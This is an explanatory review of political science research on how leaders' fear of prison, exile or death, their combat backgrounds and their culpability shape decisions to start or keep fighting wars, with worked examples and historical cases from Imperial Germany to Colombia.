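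Surveys of ordinary veterans help explain why combat might not have a simple effect. Horowitz and Stam cite a survey of retired American officers by Brunk and colleagues (1990), in which those who had been in combat were less sensitive to risk but also stricter about when force was justified. Another survey followed Americans who left high school in 1965 and found that those sent to Vietnam were later more sceptical of an active foreign policy than those who had served elsewhere. Combat may therefore change people's views of war without making them more timid in general. Such a veteran might refuse an unnecessary war and still take great risks in one that seemed justified.

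Surviving danger may not make every leader more cautious. Leaders who had fought on the winning side of a war were more likely to start wars than other combat veterans, perhaps because they remembered that war had worked. This finding is fragile, since there are few wars to study and past victory had no such effect on whether leaders started lesser disputes.

### Officers who answer to civilians

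Professional officers may be cautious less because they remember war than because they want to protect their careers. In *Are Soldiers Less War-Prone than Statesmen?*, Sechser (2004) found that states under military rule were significantly more prone to start armed conflicts than states under civilian control. This contradicts the view that soldiers are naturally more cautious than politicians. Officers may have strong incentives to favour force, but civilians in charge can punish them for a failed military venture, and Sechser raises the possibility that this threat makes them cautious.

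Generals' restraint may come from their exposure in the present. A general who advises against an invasion may be thinking about dismissal as much as about old battles. If he becomes head of state, he still has the memories but no longer has a superior who could dismiss him. Consistent with this, Horowitz and Stam found that after 1945, leaders with combat experience started more disputes under military regimes, though not in general. Hitler was a combat veteran with nobody above him, and his generals at times tried to slow him down in the 1930s.

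Territorial rivalries could also explain the link between military rule and conflict. Soldiers are more likely to take and keep power in countries with a hostile neighbour that claims their territory, and such countries would have more disputes under any government. When comparisons account for these rivalries, the link can disappear. Sechser's result is therefore good evidence against the claim that military experience makes rulers peaceful, but weaker evidence that putting a soldier in charge makes a country more aggressive.

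### Who takes a dangerous job

Former rebels have usually faced more personal danger than ordinary soldiers, because most rebellions fail and failure often means prison or death. Yet having been a rebel raised a leader's estimated probability of starting a dispute by 58%. Horowitz and Stam mainly attribute this to selection. Some foot soldiers are forced to join a rebellion, but those who rise high enough to become national leaders have usually accepted enormous risks, and they probably bring the same temperament to office.

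Rebels also tend to come to power in turbulent times, which could produce disputes by itself. The result held after the researchers accounted for recent civil war, whether the leader was a revolutionary and whether he had taken office irregularly, for example in a coup. Leaders may also learn from a successful rebellion that force works, as Mao Zedong may have done. The evidence for this is mixed. Leaders who had won as rebels were more likely to start wars, but in the raw figures those who had lost started disputes more often, in 36% of yearly records against 24% for the winners. People who lose a rebellion and still come to lead a country must be unusually persistent, and temperament explains their record better than any lesson from success. The group is small, though, so a few leaders could account for much of the difference.

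The route to power may also affect which combat veterans become leaders. After the Second World War, American voters chose Dwight Eisenhower rather than more aggressive generals such as Douglas MacArthur or Curtis LeMay. In countries where leaders take power by coup, bolder officers have the advantage. Even if combat affected cautious and bold officers identically, the two kinds of country would still end up with very different veterans in charge.

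Making a leader's position more dangerous could lead to more wars even if it makes each leader more careful, because the danger may also drive away cautious candidates. As a hypothetical example, suppose that cautious rulers start a war in 2% of years and bold ones in 10%, and that personal danger would halve either rate. If the danger also leaves the country with only bold rulers, they will start wars in 5% of years, compared with 2% under cautious rulers who faced no such danger. Nobody knows how strong either effect is among real rulers.

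### Killing a leader and frightening one

An enemy may target a leader to remove them or to change how they behave. The best-known study of assassination, *Hit or Miss?* by the economists Jones and Olken (2009), is about removal. It uses attempts on national leaders from 1875 to 2004 to compare what followed when the leader died with what followed when the leader survived. The countries in the two groups should be alike on average, since someone had tried to kill the leader in both and success often depends on luck. In November 1939, for example, Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb exploded near where he had been speaking.

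Successful assassinations of autocrats led to more moves toward democracy than failed attempts did. A leader's death tended to intensify small conflicts, but there was some evidence that it ended larger wars sooner. Jones and Olken conclude that small accidents can have a pronounced effect on history.

Comparing successful and failed assassination attempts doesn't measure how fear affects a leader, because the leaders in both groups had been in danger. A leader who survives an attempt may become frightened, angry or convinced of being protected by fate, and a successor may also be frightened by what happened to the predecessor. If fear halved the chance of war in both cases, the comparison would show no difference.

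To isolate the effect of fear, a researcher would have to compare leaders who survived an assassination attempt with similar leaders whom nobody had tried to kill. Which group a leader falls into depends much less on luck, because assassins choose their targets and are more likely to choose a leader who is already at war or who oppresses people at home. It would be better to compare leaders who escaped narrowly with those whose attackers never came close, but such cases are few and even a distant plot can frighten someone.

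Individual cases are also hard to interpret. In April 1986 American aircraft bombed Muammar Gaddafi's compound in Tripoli in response to an attack on a Berlin nightclub, but he survived. The bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie in December 1988, for which a court later convicted a Libyan intelligence officer, suggests that the raid did not frighten him into restraint. But nobody can say what Gaddafi would have done without the raid, which gave him a motive for revenge as well as a reason to be afraid.

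The threat of assassination, like the threat of prison, gives a leader a reason to hold back only if holding back would end the threat. An enemy who wants concessions therefore has to convince the leader both that the threat is real and that concessions would end it. The second is harder after a failed attempt, because the leader has little reason to trust the people who ordered it.

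## Fear of prison, exile or death, and the decision to start a war

Leaders usually have more to fear from opponents at home than from a foreign enemy, according to the Archigos data. Their fate after losing power depends heavily on how they lose it. Chiozza and Goemans, in *Leaders and International Conflict* (2011), report that 93% of leaders went unpunished after regular removal, but only 20% did after forcible removal. A prime minister about to lose an election and a general about to be overthrown in a coup will both lose their jobs, but the general will probably also go into exile, go to prison or die.

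Either leader might hope that a war would help. The general has stronger reasons both to avoid anything that could bring the coup closer and to try anything that could prevent it. Which reason matters more depends on how bad his prospects already look in peacetime.

### How good the odds have to be

Suppose that staying at peace will cost the leader an amount a. A war will cost the leader d if it fails and nothing if it succeeds. If p is the chance of success, the expected cost of the war is (1 − p) × d, and the leader does better by fighting when this is less than a. Rearranging, the leader gambles when

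p > 1 − a/d

| Cost of staying at peace (a) | Cost of a failed war (d) | The leader fights if the chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 80% |
| 90 | 100 | 10% |
| 90 | 200 | 55% |

A ruler who is fairly safe at peace will start a war only with at least an 80% chance of success. If rivals then begin plotting and the penalty for staying at peace rises to 90, the same ruler will accept a war with little more than a 10% chance of success, even though the penalty for failure is still 100. Doubling the penalty for failure would restore some caution, but doubling both penalties, to 180 and 200, would leave the threshold at 10%. Deterrence therefore depends on the gap between the two penalties as a share of the larger one, rather than on severity alone.

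If a leader is already likely to be executed even without going to war, threats of punishment for losing one add little deterrence, because no punishment is much worse than death. Only making peace safer for the leader would encourage more caution.

Downs and Rocke (1994) helped bring this idea into the study of war in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*. They treated the head of state as an agent who is supposed to act for the public but knows much more than the public does about a foreign intervention. This makes it hard for citizens to ensure that the leader is fighting for their sake.

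The formula applies only if victory makes the leader safe. If the leader would still face a penalty of s after winning, the threshold becomes (d − a)/(d − s). With a = 90, d = 100 and s = 80, the leader needs a 50% chance of success instead of 10%. If s is as high as a, even certain victory is no better than peace. Victory abroad may not solve a leader's troubles if they have little to do with foreign policy. Winston Churchill lost an election within months of Germany's surrender in 1945, and George H. W. Bush lost one the year after the Gulf War.

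### Insecure leaders who kept the peace

Political scientists have long suspected leaders of starting diversionary wars, which are wars meant to protect their position at home. Gambling for resurrection is one possible explanation. Others are psychological. A leader might blame a foreign enemy for failures at home, or a foreign threat might persuade people to put aside their complaints and rally around the government.

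The evidence for all this was disappointing. The political scientist Patrick James wrote in 1987 that "seldom has so much common sense in theory found so little support in practice", a remark Goemans quotes in a review of the research. One study found that British governments behaved more aggressively abroad when the prime minister's party was less popular. Another found no significant link between American presidents' popularity and their use of force.

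Some researchers expected the opposite pattern, with secure leaders more willing to risk a defeat because they could survive it. In 2003, Chiozza and Goemans tested the two views in *Peace through Insecurity*, using data on 1,364 leaders between 1919 and 1992. The data had a separate record for each leader in each year, so 1953 has one for Harry Truman and another for Dwight Eisenhower, who decided that year to start a crisis with Guatemala. A crisis here means a leader's threat or use of force against another state, and many crises stop short of war.

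Chiozza and Goemans found that leaders at greater risk of losing office started fewer crises. An autocrat with a low risk of losing office had a 2.4% chance of starting a crisis in a given year, compared with 0.8% for an autocrat with a high risk. Democratic leaders started about half as many crises as autocrats, but this difference disappeared after accounting for their greater risk of losing office. The researchers also found no sign that people rallied around their leader. An autocrat at peace had a 2.1% chance of losing office in a year when a crisis was unlikely and a 13.1% chance when one was very likely.

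The results were puzzling in one respect, because conflict did not seem to cost leaders much. These are an autocrat's estimated chances of losing office in a given year:

| Situation | Chance of losing office |
|---|---|
| At peace | 6.8% |
| After a victory | 2.9% |
| After a draw | 3.2% |
| After a defeat | 5.8% |

Defeat was no more dangerous to an autocrat's hold on office than peace. If autocrats cared only about staying in office, they would have nothing to lose from a conflict. The threshold in the formula would then be about zero, and the autocrats most at risk of losing office should have been the keenest to fight.

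Part of the answer is that leaders can lose more than office. According to the University of Rochester's *Leaders and Conflict*, an online summary of Goemans's research, leaders who lost a war were significantly more likely to suffer exile, prison or death than if they had not fought. For most leaders, defeat can therefore be much worse than peace, even if it hardly changes their chance of losing office.

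The 2003 analysis also treated losing an election and falling to a coup as the same event. Most removals follow regular procedures, such as elections, so its averaged results mainly describe leaders who could expect a safe retirement and obscure how leaders who feared a coup behaved.

### Separating elections from coups

In the 2011 book, Chiozza and Goemans estimated the risks of regular and forcible removal separately and asked how each affected a leader's chance of starting a crisis. The leaders they studied started 342 crises.

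Because danger to a leader can be a result of a conflict as well as a cause, they estimated a simultaneous-equation model, with one equation for starting a crisis, one for regular removal and one for forcible removal. The estimation has two steps:

1. Using background facts about the leader and the country, such as the leader's age and the number of neighbouring states, they predict each leader's yearly risk of regular removal, risk of forcible removal and likelihood of starting a crisis.
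2. They use the two predicted removal risks to explain who actually started crises, and the predicted likelihood of a crisis to explain who actually lost office.

The first step replaces what happened with what an observer could have predicted from the background facts. This works only if some of those facts affect one side of the relationship and not the other. For example, suppose old age makes leaders more likely to lose power but doesn't otherwise affect their quarrels with other countries. If old leaders start fewer crises, the likely reason is the danger of losing office. In the other direction, a country with many borders has more neighbours to quarrel with, but its borders shouldn't make a coup more likely.

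A higher risk of forcible removal made leaders more likely to start a crisis, while a higher risk of regular removal made them less likely to. When the yearly risk of forcible removal rose from 10% to 30%, the chance that an average leader of a mixed regime, one between autocracy and democracy, would start a crisis rose from 8.1% to 13.6%. The same rise in the risk of regular removal reduced an average parliamentary leader's chance from 1.1% to almost zero. A 10% yearly risk of being overthrown is already high, so the first comparison covers only leaders who were already in serious danger.

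The formula alone does not explain why fear of losing an election should make leaders more peaceful, because a likely defeat also makes staying at peace worse for them, which should lower the threshold. One explanation is that a war does little to prevent that defeat. Goemans found that international conflict barely affected the risk of regular removal, though it significantly affected the risk of forcible removal. A prime minister who is behind in the polls therefore has little to gain from winning a war and might not be in office long enough to enjoy the victory, while losing could put a safe retirement in doubt.

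### Two ways a war might save a leader

Chiozza and Goemans propose two mechanisms by which fear of a coup could lead to war. In gambling for survival, the leader bets on winning, because victory raises the army's prestige and makes soldiers less willing to join a plot. In fighting for survival, the conflict protects the leader whatever its outcome, because it gives the leader a reason to send dangerous officers to the front, keep regiments away from the capital or let restless troops enrich themselves by looting.

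The second idea is very old. In the Bible, King David gets rid of Uriah the Hittite by having him placed where the fighting is worst. Idi Amin's invasion of Tanzania, which began as a pursuit of his own mutinous soldiers, may have served a similar purpose. After Tanzanian forces retook the border area, they found the bodies of 120 Ugandan soldiers where there had been no fighting. Goemans reports that the Tanzanian commanders concluded these were mutineers whom Amin's men had executed and left there to look like battle casualties.

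Sending a rival to war can also backfire. The French government was glad to have Napoleon in Egypt in 1798, but he came home the next year and overthrew it.

Statistics in the online appendix to the 2011 book help to separate the two mechanisms. They concern how the risk of forcible removal changed with a leader's part in a conflict and with its outcome. For leaders outside democracies in years when the economy was shrinking, the estimates imply the following:

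| Leader's situation | Risk of forcible removal, compared with no conflict |
|---|---|
| Started the conflict | about one third |
| Target of another state's attack | about the same |
| Won a crisis short of war | about one quarter, but uncertain |
| Lost a crisis short of war | about 4 times |
| Lost a war | about 13 times |

The contrast between attackers and targets fits the theory of fighting for survival. Both have a foreign enemy to rally people against, but only the attacker chooses when to fight and can plan in advance which units to send. The figures give less support to gambling for survival, which requires victory to make a leader safer. The estimate for winning a war is too imprecise to show whether it does, and the estimated effect of winning a lesser crisis could be due to chance.

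These figures can also be used to estimate roughly how likely victory must be for the gamble to make sense. Suppose a ruler has a 10% chance of being overthrown in a year of peace. If defeat in war multiplies the danger at each moment by 13, the chance over the year rises to about 74%. Even if victory removed the danger completely, the ruler would need an 86% chance of winning for war to be no riskier than peace. For a ruler who starts with a 30% risk, defeat makes overthrow almost certain, and the required chance of winning falls to 70%. In lesser crises, where defeat is less dangerous, the two rulers would need chances of 70% and 60%.

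This crude calculation covers only one year, assumes that the same multiples apply to everyone and leaves out all other harms and benefits. But it suggests that fear of a coup makes a risky war more attractive, as the theory predicts, though not enough for most frightened rulers to accept a war they will probably lose. A ruler with a 30% risk of overthrow should still want to be the clear favourite to win, and only one who is more likely than not to lose power anyway should accept a probable defeat.

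Goemans names the Falklands War as a case in which leaders fought to forestall a coup. Argentina's military government, led by Leopoldo Galtieri, seized the islands from Britain in April 1982. It lost them by mid-June, and Galtieri fell from power within days. A court later sent him to prison for mishandling the war.

Fighting for survival may therefore explain more of the crises than gambling does, since it doesn't require the leader to expect a victory. A leader who only wants to keep the army busy would also do better with a small conflict that carries little risk of defeat, whereas a gambler needs a victory that people at home will notice. But attackers may face a low risk of overthrow because rulers attack when they are already confident of the army's loyalty, in which case the conflict didn't make them safer.

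### Fear or temperament?

The simultaneous-equation model is meant to rule out such explanations, but it can do so only if its assumptions are right. Chiozza and Goemans assume that several background factors, including civil war, the leader's age, how the leader came to power and the outcomes of earlier conflicts, affect a leader's decision to start a crisis only by changing the risk of removal.

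The way a leader came to power is the most doubtful of these. Leaders who staged a coup are more likely to be overthrown themselves and are probably bolder than other leaders, so the model's estimate of the effect of fear could reflect their temperament instead.

Civil war is a problem too, because governments sometimes chase rebels across a border, which can start a crisis with a neighbour even if the ruler feels safe. In 2003, Chiozza and Goemans wrote that they knew of no theory linking a leader's age to the decision to start a conflict. Two years later, Horowitz, McDermott and Stam reported in *Leader Age, Regime Type, and Violent International Relations* that older leaders were generally more likely to start militarized disputes.

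The assumption about earlier conflicts can be checked against the 2003 data. In those data, defeat was strongly associated with starting a crisis but had no overall effect on the chance of losing office, so the association can't be mainly due to fear of losing office. Some of it comes from using yearly records, since many crises begin and end in the same year, but a defeated country may also want revenge or its territory back.

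Chiozza and Goemans tested how much this mattered by letting the outcomes of conflicts affect new crises directly. Insecure leaders still started fewer crises, and the result was very unlikely to be chance. But this reasonable change in the assumptions halved the estimated effect, from a coefficient of −0.33 to −0.165. The exact percentages in the later book come from a model of the same kind, which is a good reason not to take them too literally.

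The book is also inconsistent about which assumptions it used. A table in its appendix leaves the country's population out of the equations for losing office, but the computer code printed a few pages later includes it. The table and the code also differ on which equations include the time since the last crisis. These may be simple slips, but the method depends on which variables go in which equation.

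Finally, the model measures danger only roughly. It classifies about 96% of cases correctly when predicting forcible removal, but forcible removal is so rare that always predicting the leader's survival would also be right nearly every time. A better measure compares pairs of records, one in which the leader was overthrown and one in which the leader was not. The model assigns the higher risk to the record with the overthrow about 79% of the time. Chiozza and Goemans allow for the uncertainty in these predictions by repeating the whole analysis on 1,000 random resamples of their data.

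Temperament could explain why leaders in danger of a coup started more crises. It explains less well why leaders in danger of losing an election started fewer, unless timid politicians are also bad at winning votes. Researchers can also study elections in a separate way.

### Presidents in their last term

Many constitutions limit how long a president may serve. A president in a final permitted term cannot lose the next election because they cannot run in it. The timing of that term is usually fixed years in advance, so it doesn't depend on the president's popularity or on relations with other countries at the time.

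A president who is behind in the polls may hope that winning a war will save the presidency, but one who has reached the term limit will leave office however the war goes. Term limits therefore show how leaders act when voters can no longer reward or punish them. If elections restrain leaders, those in their last term should start more conflicts.

Two studies found a link between term limits and international conflict. In *War and the Reelection Motive*, Zeigler, Pierskalla and Mazumder (2014) examined militarized disputes involving 48 democracies with term limits and found that leaders in their final term were more likely to start a dispute than leaders who could run again. In *Democratic Peace and Electoral Accountability*, Conconi, Sahuguet and Zanardi (2014) studied conflicts between pairs of countries from 1816 to 2001. Two democracies were generally less likely to fight each other than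 any other pair, but this did not hold for democracies whose leaders had reached a binding term limit. The pattern of disputes also differed between a leader's last term and the one before it.

Comparing first and last terms is useful because it holds the country's history, neighbours and constitution roughly constant, but which term a leader is in isn't random. Leaders in a last term are older than they were in their first, have more experience and have won at least one more election. In the 2003 data, leaders became more likely to start crises the longer they had been in office, after accounting for their risk of losing it. Some of the difference between first and last terms may therefore be due to experience. A fairer test would compare last-term presidents with leaders who have served just as long and can run again.

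An older finding points in the same direction. In a 1991 study cited by Chiozza and Goemans, Gaubatz found that democracies were more likely to become involved in wars early in the electoral cycle, when the next vote was a long way off. The objection about experience is weaker here, because a leader who has just won a second election has only slightly more experience than one who is about to face it.

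But elections don't always restrain leaders. Zeigler and colleagues also found that leaders were more likely to start disputes when the economy was weak, but only if they could run again. This looks like gambling for resurrection by people who had no reason to fear prison. In the formula, a recession makes an election defeat more likely, so the leader stands to lose more by doing nothing.

That finding is hard to reconcile with the 2011 estimate that a greater risk of regular removal made parliamentary leaders almost certain not to start a crisis. The two studies may measure different things. A militarized dispute can be as minor as a naval display, which does a leader little harm if it achieves nothing, while an international crisis is usually more serious. An unpopular president might send ships toward a rival's coast without wanting to risk a war. It may also matter that many leaders with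 term limits are presidents, who face fixed election dates, whereas prime ministers can often lose office between elections. On present evidence, it seems safer to say that elections discourage serious conflicts on the whole than that every leader who fears losing an election becomes more peaceful.

### When peace requires a concession

The discussion so far has assumed that a leader can keep the peace by doing nothing. Often, though, a leader can avoid a war only by giving something up, such as territory, and people at home may punish the leader for that too. Debs and Goemans (2010) model bargaining in this situation.

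A made-up example shows how the risk of losing office and the punishment for losing it combine. A neighbour demands a province. Giving it up would raise the leader's chance of losing office by 20 percentage points. Fighting would raise it by an average of 10 points across victory and defeat, and would also leave the leader 5 units worse off in other ways. Compared with fighting, conceding therefore adds 10 points of risk but avoids the 5-unit loss.

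| What losing office costs the leader | Cost of the added risk | Saved by not fighting | The leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (a comfortable retirement) | 2 | 5 | concedes |
| 100 (prison) | 10 | 5 | fights |

Now suppose the result of the dispute hardly matters at home, so conceding adds only 1 point of risk. Even the leader who would go to prison then concedes, because the added risk is a loss of 1 and the war is a loss of 5.

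Debs and Goemans tested their theory against the record of wars and found that it correctly predicted which types of non-democratic regime became involved in them. This matters because most research on the subject compares democracies with dictatorships, which differ in many ways. Dictatorships also differ from each other, but these results don't depend on comparing dictators with elected leaders.

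Their account also shows that a frightened leader can end up at war without being reckless or even aggressive. The leader in the example didn't start the quarrel and would have preferred no demand at all. The war happens because the neighbour wants more than the leader can safely give. If the neighbour understood this, it might ask for less.

Goemans describes a theory that foreign opponents recognise when a leader needs a fight and avoid providing the opportunity. According to the University of Rochester summary, leaders were more often both the targets and the initiators of conflict when they were secure in office. If rivals do avoid desperate leaders, those leaders start fewer wars than they would like, which makes the effect of fear harder to detect.

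## Blame for starting a war, and the decision to keep fighting

Once a war has begun, a leader no longer has the safe choice of staying out. If the war goes badly, the leader can settle for less than the government promised or fight on in the hope of something better. While the fighting continues, the leader can still say that victory is coming. A settlement makes the loss official, and people can then compare its terms with the promises and the number of dead.

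A leader who started a war may fight on when a successor would settle. Suppose that fighting on has a 25% chance of victory and otherwise ends in total defeat. The leader who started the war expects to go to prison after a poor settlement, a personal penalty of 80. Total defeat would bring a penalty of 100 and victory none, so the expected penalty for fighting on is 75, and the leader keeps fighting. A successor from the opposition could blame the predecessor for a poor settlement, so the penalty for settling would be only 10. Even if total defeat would bring this successor a penalty of just 50, the expected penalty for fighting on is 37.5, so the successor settles. As with the threshold for starting a war, the first leader gambles because the safer choice is almost as bad as failure.

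### Small defeats and large ones

In *War and Punishment*, Goemans (2000) used this reasoning to explain why some wars drag on. In this theory, two sides fight until each has learned enough about the other's strength to agree on how the war would probably end. They could then settle on terms that reflect that expected outcome, but whether a leader will accept them depends partly on what would happen to that leader at home.

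Goemans compares three kinds of regime. Democratic leaders may lose office after a defeat, but they can usually expect to retire safely. Dictators who exclude most people from power can often survive a small defeat through repression, but a disastrous one may destroy the army that protects them. Both therefore have reasons to get out of a losing war early. In mixed regimes, several groups compete for power, but much of the population has no access to it. Leaders of these regimes use too much repression to expect a peaceful retirement, and that repression may still fail to protect them from public anger.

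In *Fighting for Survival* (2000), an article based on the same theory, Goemans reports that only leaders of mixed regimes are likely to lose power and also suffer exile, prison or death whether they lose a war moderately or disastrously. This truncated punishment gives them little reason to accept a moderate loss. Wars in which a mixed regime was losing lasted longer than other wars and killed more soldiers on both sides.

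The theory also explains why a leader might demand more as the war goes worse. As casualties and taxes mount, people expect more in return, and a small gain that would have satisfied them in the first month seems insulting in the third year. A leader who can survive only by winning a large prize will therefore raise the country's war aims even as the chance of achieving them falls. The enemy can also see how the war is going and will be inclined to offer less, so the two sides' terms move further apart.

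### Germany in the First World War

Imperial Germany is Goemans's main example of a mixed regime. Every man over 25 could vote for the national parliament, but the Kaiser chose the chancellor, and Prussia, by far the largest state, gave richer taxpayers more voting power. Industrial workers had a large party and strong unions but no share in government.

Germany's plan for a quick victory failed within weeks. In November 1914 Erich von Falkenhayn, who commanded the army, told the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, that Germany could not defeat Britain, France and Russia together and should seek a separate peace with one of them. The war went on for four more years. Goemans argues that the chance of losing office cannot by itself explain why German and Russian leaders kept fighting a war they realised they were losing, but that the fate they expected after losing office can. German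 leaders feared that soldiers who came home with nothing to show for the war would demand a share of power, through reform or revolution.

Two later decisions look like gambles for resurrection. In January 1917 Germany's leaders decided to let submarines sink merchant ships without warning, although they knew this would probably bring the United States into the war, as it did in April. In March 1918 General Erich Ludendorff, who by then largely directed the war, launched a huge offensive in France. Prince Max of Baden, a future chancellor, had asked him what would happen if it failed, and by Max's account Ludendorff answered that Germany would have to perish.

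The historian Fritz Fischer explained these choices differently, arguing in 1961 that Germany had sought to dominate Europe from the outset. In September 1914, while the army still hoped to defeat France quickly, Bethmann Hollweg approved a programme that included annexations and control over Belgium. If the aims were already that large when Germany seemed to be winning, fear of punishment for losing cannot have been the main reason for them. The evidence for Goemans's theory would then have to come from how the aims changed later.

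German leaders also had some grounds for hope. The navy's chief of staff calculated that the submarines would force Britain to give in within about five months, before American troops could make a difference. He was badly wrong, but a leader who believed him would have taken the risk even if he could expect a safe retirement. The offensive of 1918 followed Russia's defeat, which had freed many divisions to fight in France.

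A theory about the fate of "the leader" is also hard to apply when the person with the most to lose isn't the one making the decision, because it's unclear whose fate mattered. Bethmann Hollweg opposed the submarine campaign for a long time, then gave way to the generals, who helped force him out in July 1917. The Kaiser still held the throne but had little control over the war by then.

Democracies did not behave quite as the theory predicts either. Britain and France fought on through 1917, when much of the French army mutinied and Russia collapsed, although Goemans expects democracies to withdraw quickly from wars they are not winning. But American help gave them good reason to expect victory, so this is only weak evidence against the theory. In a review quoted by the publisher of *War and Punishment*, the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow wrote that readers might question the overall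 thesis but had to take it seriously. Fear of revolution plausibly helps explain Germany's decisions, but the decisions do not show how much.

### Who counts as culpable

Goemans's theory predicts that two leaders of the same regime will behave alike. Croco instead asks whether people can connect the particular leader with the war. Croco (2011), in *The Decider's Dilemma*, counts a leader as culpable in either of two situations:

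1. The leader was in office when the war began.
2. The leader came to power during the war and has a political connection to a culpable predecessor.

A leader can therefore be culpable without having wanted the war, and even if the other side attacked first. Culpability can also pass from one leader to the next. Gordon Brown had been in Tony Blair's cabinet when Britain invaded Iraq, so he inherited culpability when he succeeded Blair as prime minister in 2007. Dwight Eisenhower was not culpable for the Korean War, because his party was in opposition when President Truman entered the war.

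*Understanding Leader Behavior*, a set of slides by Croco, uses data on 85 wars, 291 warring states and 396 leaders. Croco found that people at home were willing to punish culpable leaders who lost but spared other leaders who lost. Culpable leaders were also more likely to achieve a favourable outcome. The analysis used one record per leader for each month of war. In any given month, the odds that a leader would fight on rather than settle for a loss or a draw were about twice as high for culpable leaders, and the odds of winning rather than settling were 2.7 times as high.

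Accounting for the balance of forces, the enemy's aims and the type of government reduced these figures only slightly, to 1.9 and 2.6, although the first became less certain. The second figure matters for the idea of gambling because culpable leaders should not have won more often if they fought on only in hopeless wars. At least some of them seem to have held out in wars they had a real chance of winning, where a less exposed leader might have given up too soon.

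People also have to be able to punish the leader. Saddam Hussein was plainly culpable for the invasion of Kuwait and was badly defeated in 1991, but he remained in power for another 12 years because he had killed or frightened off almost anyone who could have removed him. Croco and Jessica Weeks (2016) therefore considered both factors in their study of leaders involved in wars since 1945. They found that a war's outcome affected how long leaders stayed in office mainly when they were both culpable and vulnerable to removal.

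This helps explain why research on war and loss of office has produced weak results. Debs and Goemans found that democratic leaders' time in office depends relatively little on how wars end. But an average for all democratic leaders combines those whom voters blame for a war with those who inherited it. If Croco and Weeks are right, defeat mainly threatens the leaders whom voters blame, and the average understates their risk of losing office.

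### Civil wars

Leaders on both sides of a civil war may have even more to fear from defeat than a president who loses a distant war, because they will usually have to live in the same country as their enemies. Prorok (2015), in *Leader Incentives and Civil War Outcomes*, examined state and rebel leaders in civil wars under way between 1980 and 2011. Prorok defines responsible leaders much as Croco does, and also includes those with family ties to the first leader.

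Responsible leaders were 65% to 96% more likely than others to be punished for poor performance in the war. They were 69% less likely to make concessions to end it, and about four times as likely to see it end in either a major victory or total defeat. Croco's results suggest mainly more victories, whereas Prorok's suggest more victories and more total defeats. Prorok's pattern is closer to what a gamble should produce, because a leader who refuses a moderate loss will sometimes win and sometimes lose everything.

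Angola is the main case in Prorok's earlier dissertation, *Leader Incentives and the Termination of Civil War* (2013). Jonas Savimbi led the rebel movement UNITA from its foundation. Negotiations at Gbadolite in 1989 and agreements signed at Bicesse in 1991 and Lusaka in 1994 all failed to end the war. Prorok attributes this largely to Savimbi's vulnerability to punishment by rivals in UNITA and by the government. Soldiers killed him in February 2002, and UNITA's remaining leaders made peace within six weeks. But UNITA was close to defeat by then, so it is unclear whether Savimbi had been the last obstacle to peace or his successors lacked the means to keep fighting.

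Prorok found a more hopeful example in Colombia. The government and the FARC, the country's largest rebel group, began peace talks in 2012, shortly after both had come under new leaders who weren't responsible for the war. Prorok wrote in 2015 that it was too early to know whether the talks would succeed, and the two sides signed a peace agreement the next year. But leaders who didn't start a war aren't always willing to end it. Álvaro Uribe, the previous president, was a boy when the fighting began in the 1960s, and he spent eight years trying to defeat the FARC by force.

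### Who carries out the punishment

These studies suggest that a leader who inherits a war can end it fairly safely. Sudduth (2020) disagrees in *Who Punishes the Leader?*, which covers 311 leaders in 79 countries who were in power during a civil war between 1989 and 2015. Insiders, such as ministers and members of a ruling junta, attempted 20 coups during these wars, and outsiders, mostly junior and middle-ranking officers, attempted another 20.

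Insiders have little reason to overthrow a culpable leader when the war is going badly. They helped make the decisions that led to the war, so any insider who took over would inherit the blame. Junior officers have more reason to act, because they are free of that blame and they or their men are dying. Insiders also have more reason to overthrow a leader who isn't culpable, because that leader will be more willing to negotiate, and a peace deal usually gives the rebels some share of power that the insiders would have to give up.

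Sierra Leone had both kinds of coup in one war. Joseph Momoh was president when rebels invaded in March 1991. He gave his soldiers too little training, pay and equipment, and in April 1992 Captain Valentine Strasser and other junior officers overthrew him. Strasser had played no part in Momoh's government. When the rebels proved hard to defeat, Strasser began a peace process. In January 1996 his deputy, Julius Maada Bio, removed him in a dispute over how to conduct it. Bio then reopened the talks, so Strasser did not lose power simply for wanting peace.

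Sudduth's estimates fit this pattern. They compare a relatively low level of government casualties with a relatively high one. For culpable leaders, the higher level raised the estimated monthly chance of an outsider coup from 0.06% to 0.09%. For leaders who were not culpable, it raised the estimated monthly chance of an insider coup during peace negotiations from 0.4% to 1.6%, and the higher rate would add up to about 18% over a year. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable because the second covers only periods of negotiation, and all of them are rough because there were so few coups.

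Sudduth concludes that culpability affects who punishes leaders but not how likely punishment is. The evidence doesn't fully support the claim about likelihood, because it shows that culpable and nonculpable leaders both risk punishment but not that their risks are equal. Prorok also counted other kinds of punishment, including punishment by the enemy. It seems clear that leaders can lose power for how they make peace, even in a war they had no part in starting.

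### Leaders who inherit a war and fight on

If ending a war can be dangerous for any leader, a change of leader may do less to end it than Croco's theory suggests. *Will Putin's War in Ukraine Continue Without Him?* (Cochran 2022) examined 85 leaders involved in long and costly military interventions abroad. Of those who had started the war, 86% kept fighting until they left office or achieved something like a victory. Most of those who had inherited the war (66%) did the same, although they were about two and a half times as likely as those who had started it to stop short of victory.

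Cochran explains this by distinguishing four accusations that people can make after a failed war. One, that the leader should never have started the war, applies only to the leader who did. The other three are that the leader fought it badly, gave up when the war could still be won, or accepted worse peace terms than necessary. A successor who opposed the war from the beginning could still face any of these three.

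At the end of the First World War, in the autumn of 1918, the German general Erich Ludendorff demanded an armistice and left civilian politicians to arrange it. Nationalists then claimed that the politicians had betrayed an undefeated army. In 1921 nationalists assassinated Matthias Erzberger, who had called for a compromise peace in 1917 and signed the armistice for Germany. Ludendorff fled abroad in disguise but soon returned, and his fellow commander Paul von Hindenburg became president in 1925.

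In Russia, three governments faced the same losing war within a year. The tsar, who had led the country into it, lost his throne in March 1917. The Provisional Government that replaced him launched a new offensive that summer and fell in November. Lenin's Bolsheviks, who had opposed the war throughout, then accepted extremely harsh terms to get out of it. Neither the Provisional Government nor the Bolsheviks had started the war, so blame for starting it doesn't explain why only the Bolsheviks stopped fighting.

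Cochran's figures group together all leaders who inherited a war, so they do not directly test Croco's theory. Yuri Andropov, for example, was one of the few men who decided on the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, and he continued the war after he became leader in 1982. Croco would count him as culpable. But Mikhail Gorbachev, who withdrew the army, was on the party's Central Committee in 1979 and was a junior member of its ruling Politburo, so a definition based on political ties would make him culpable too.

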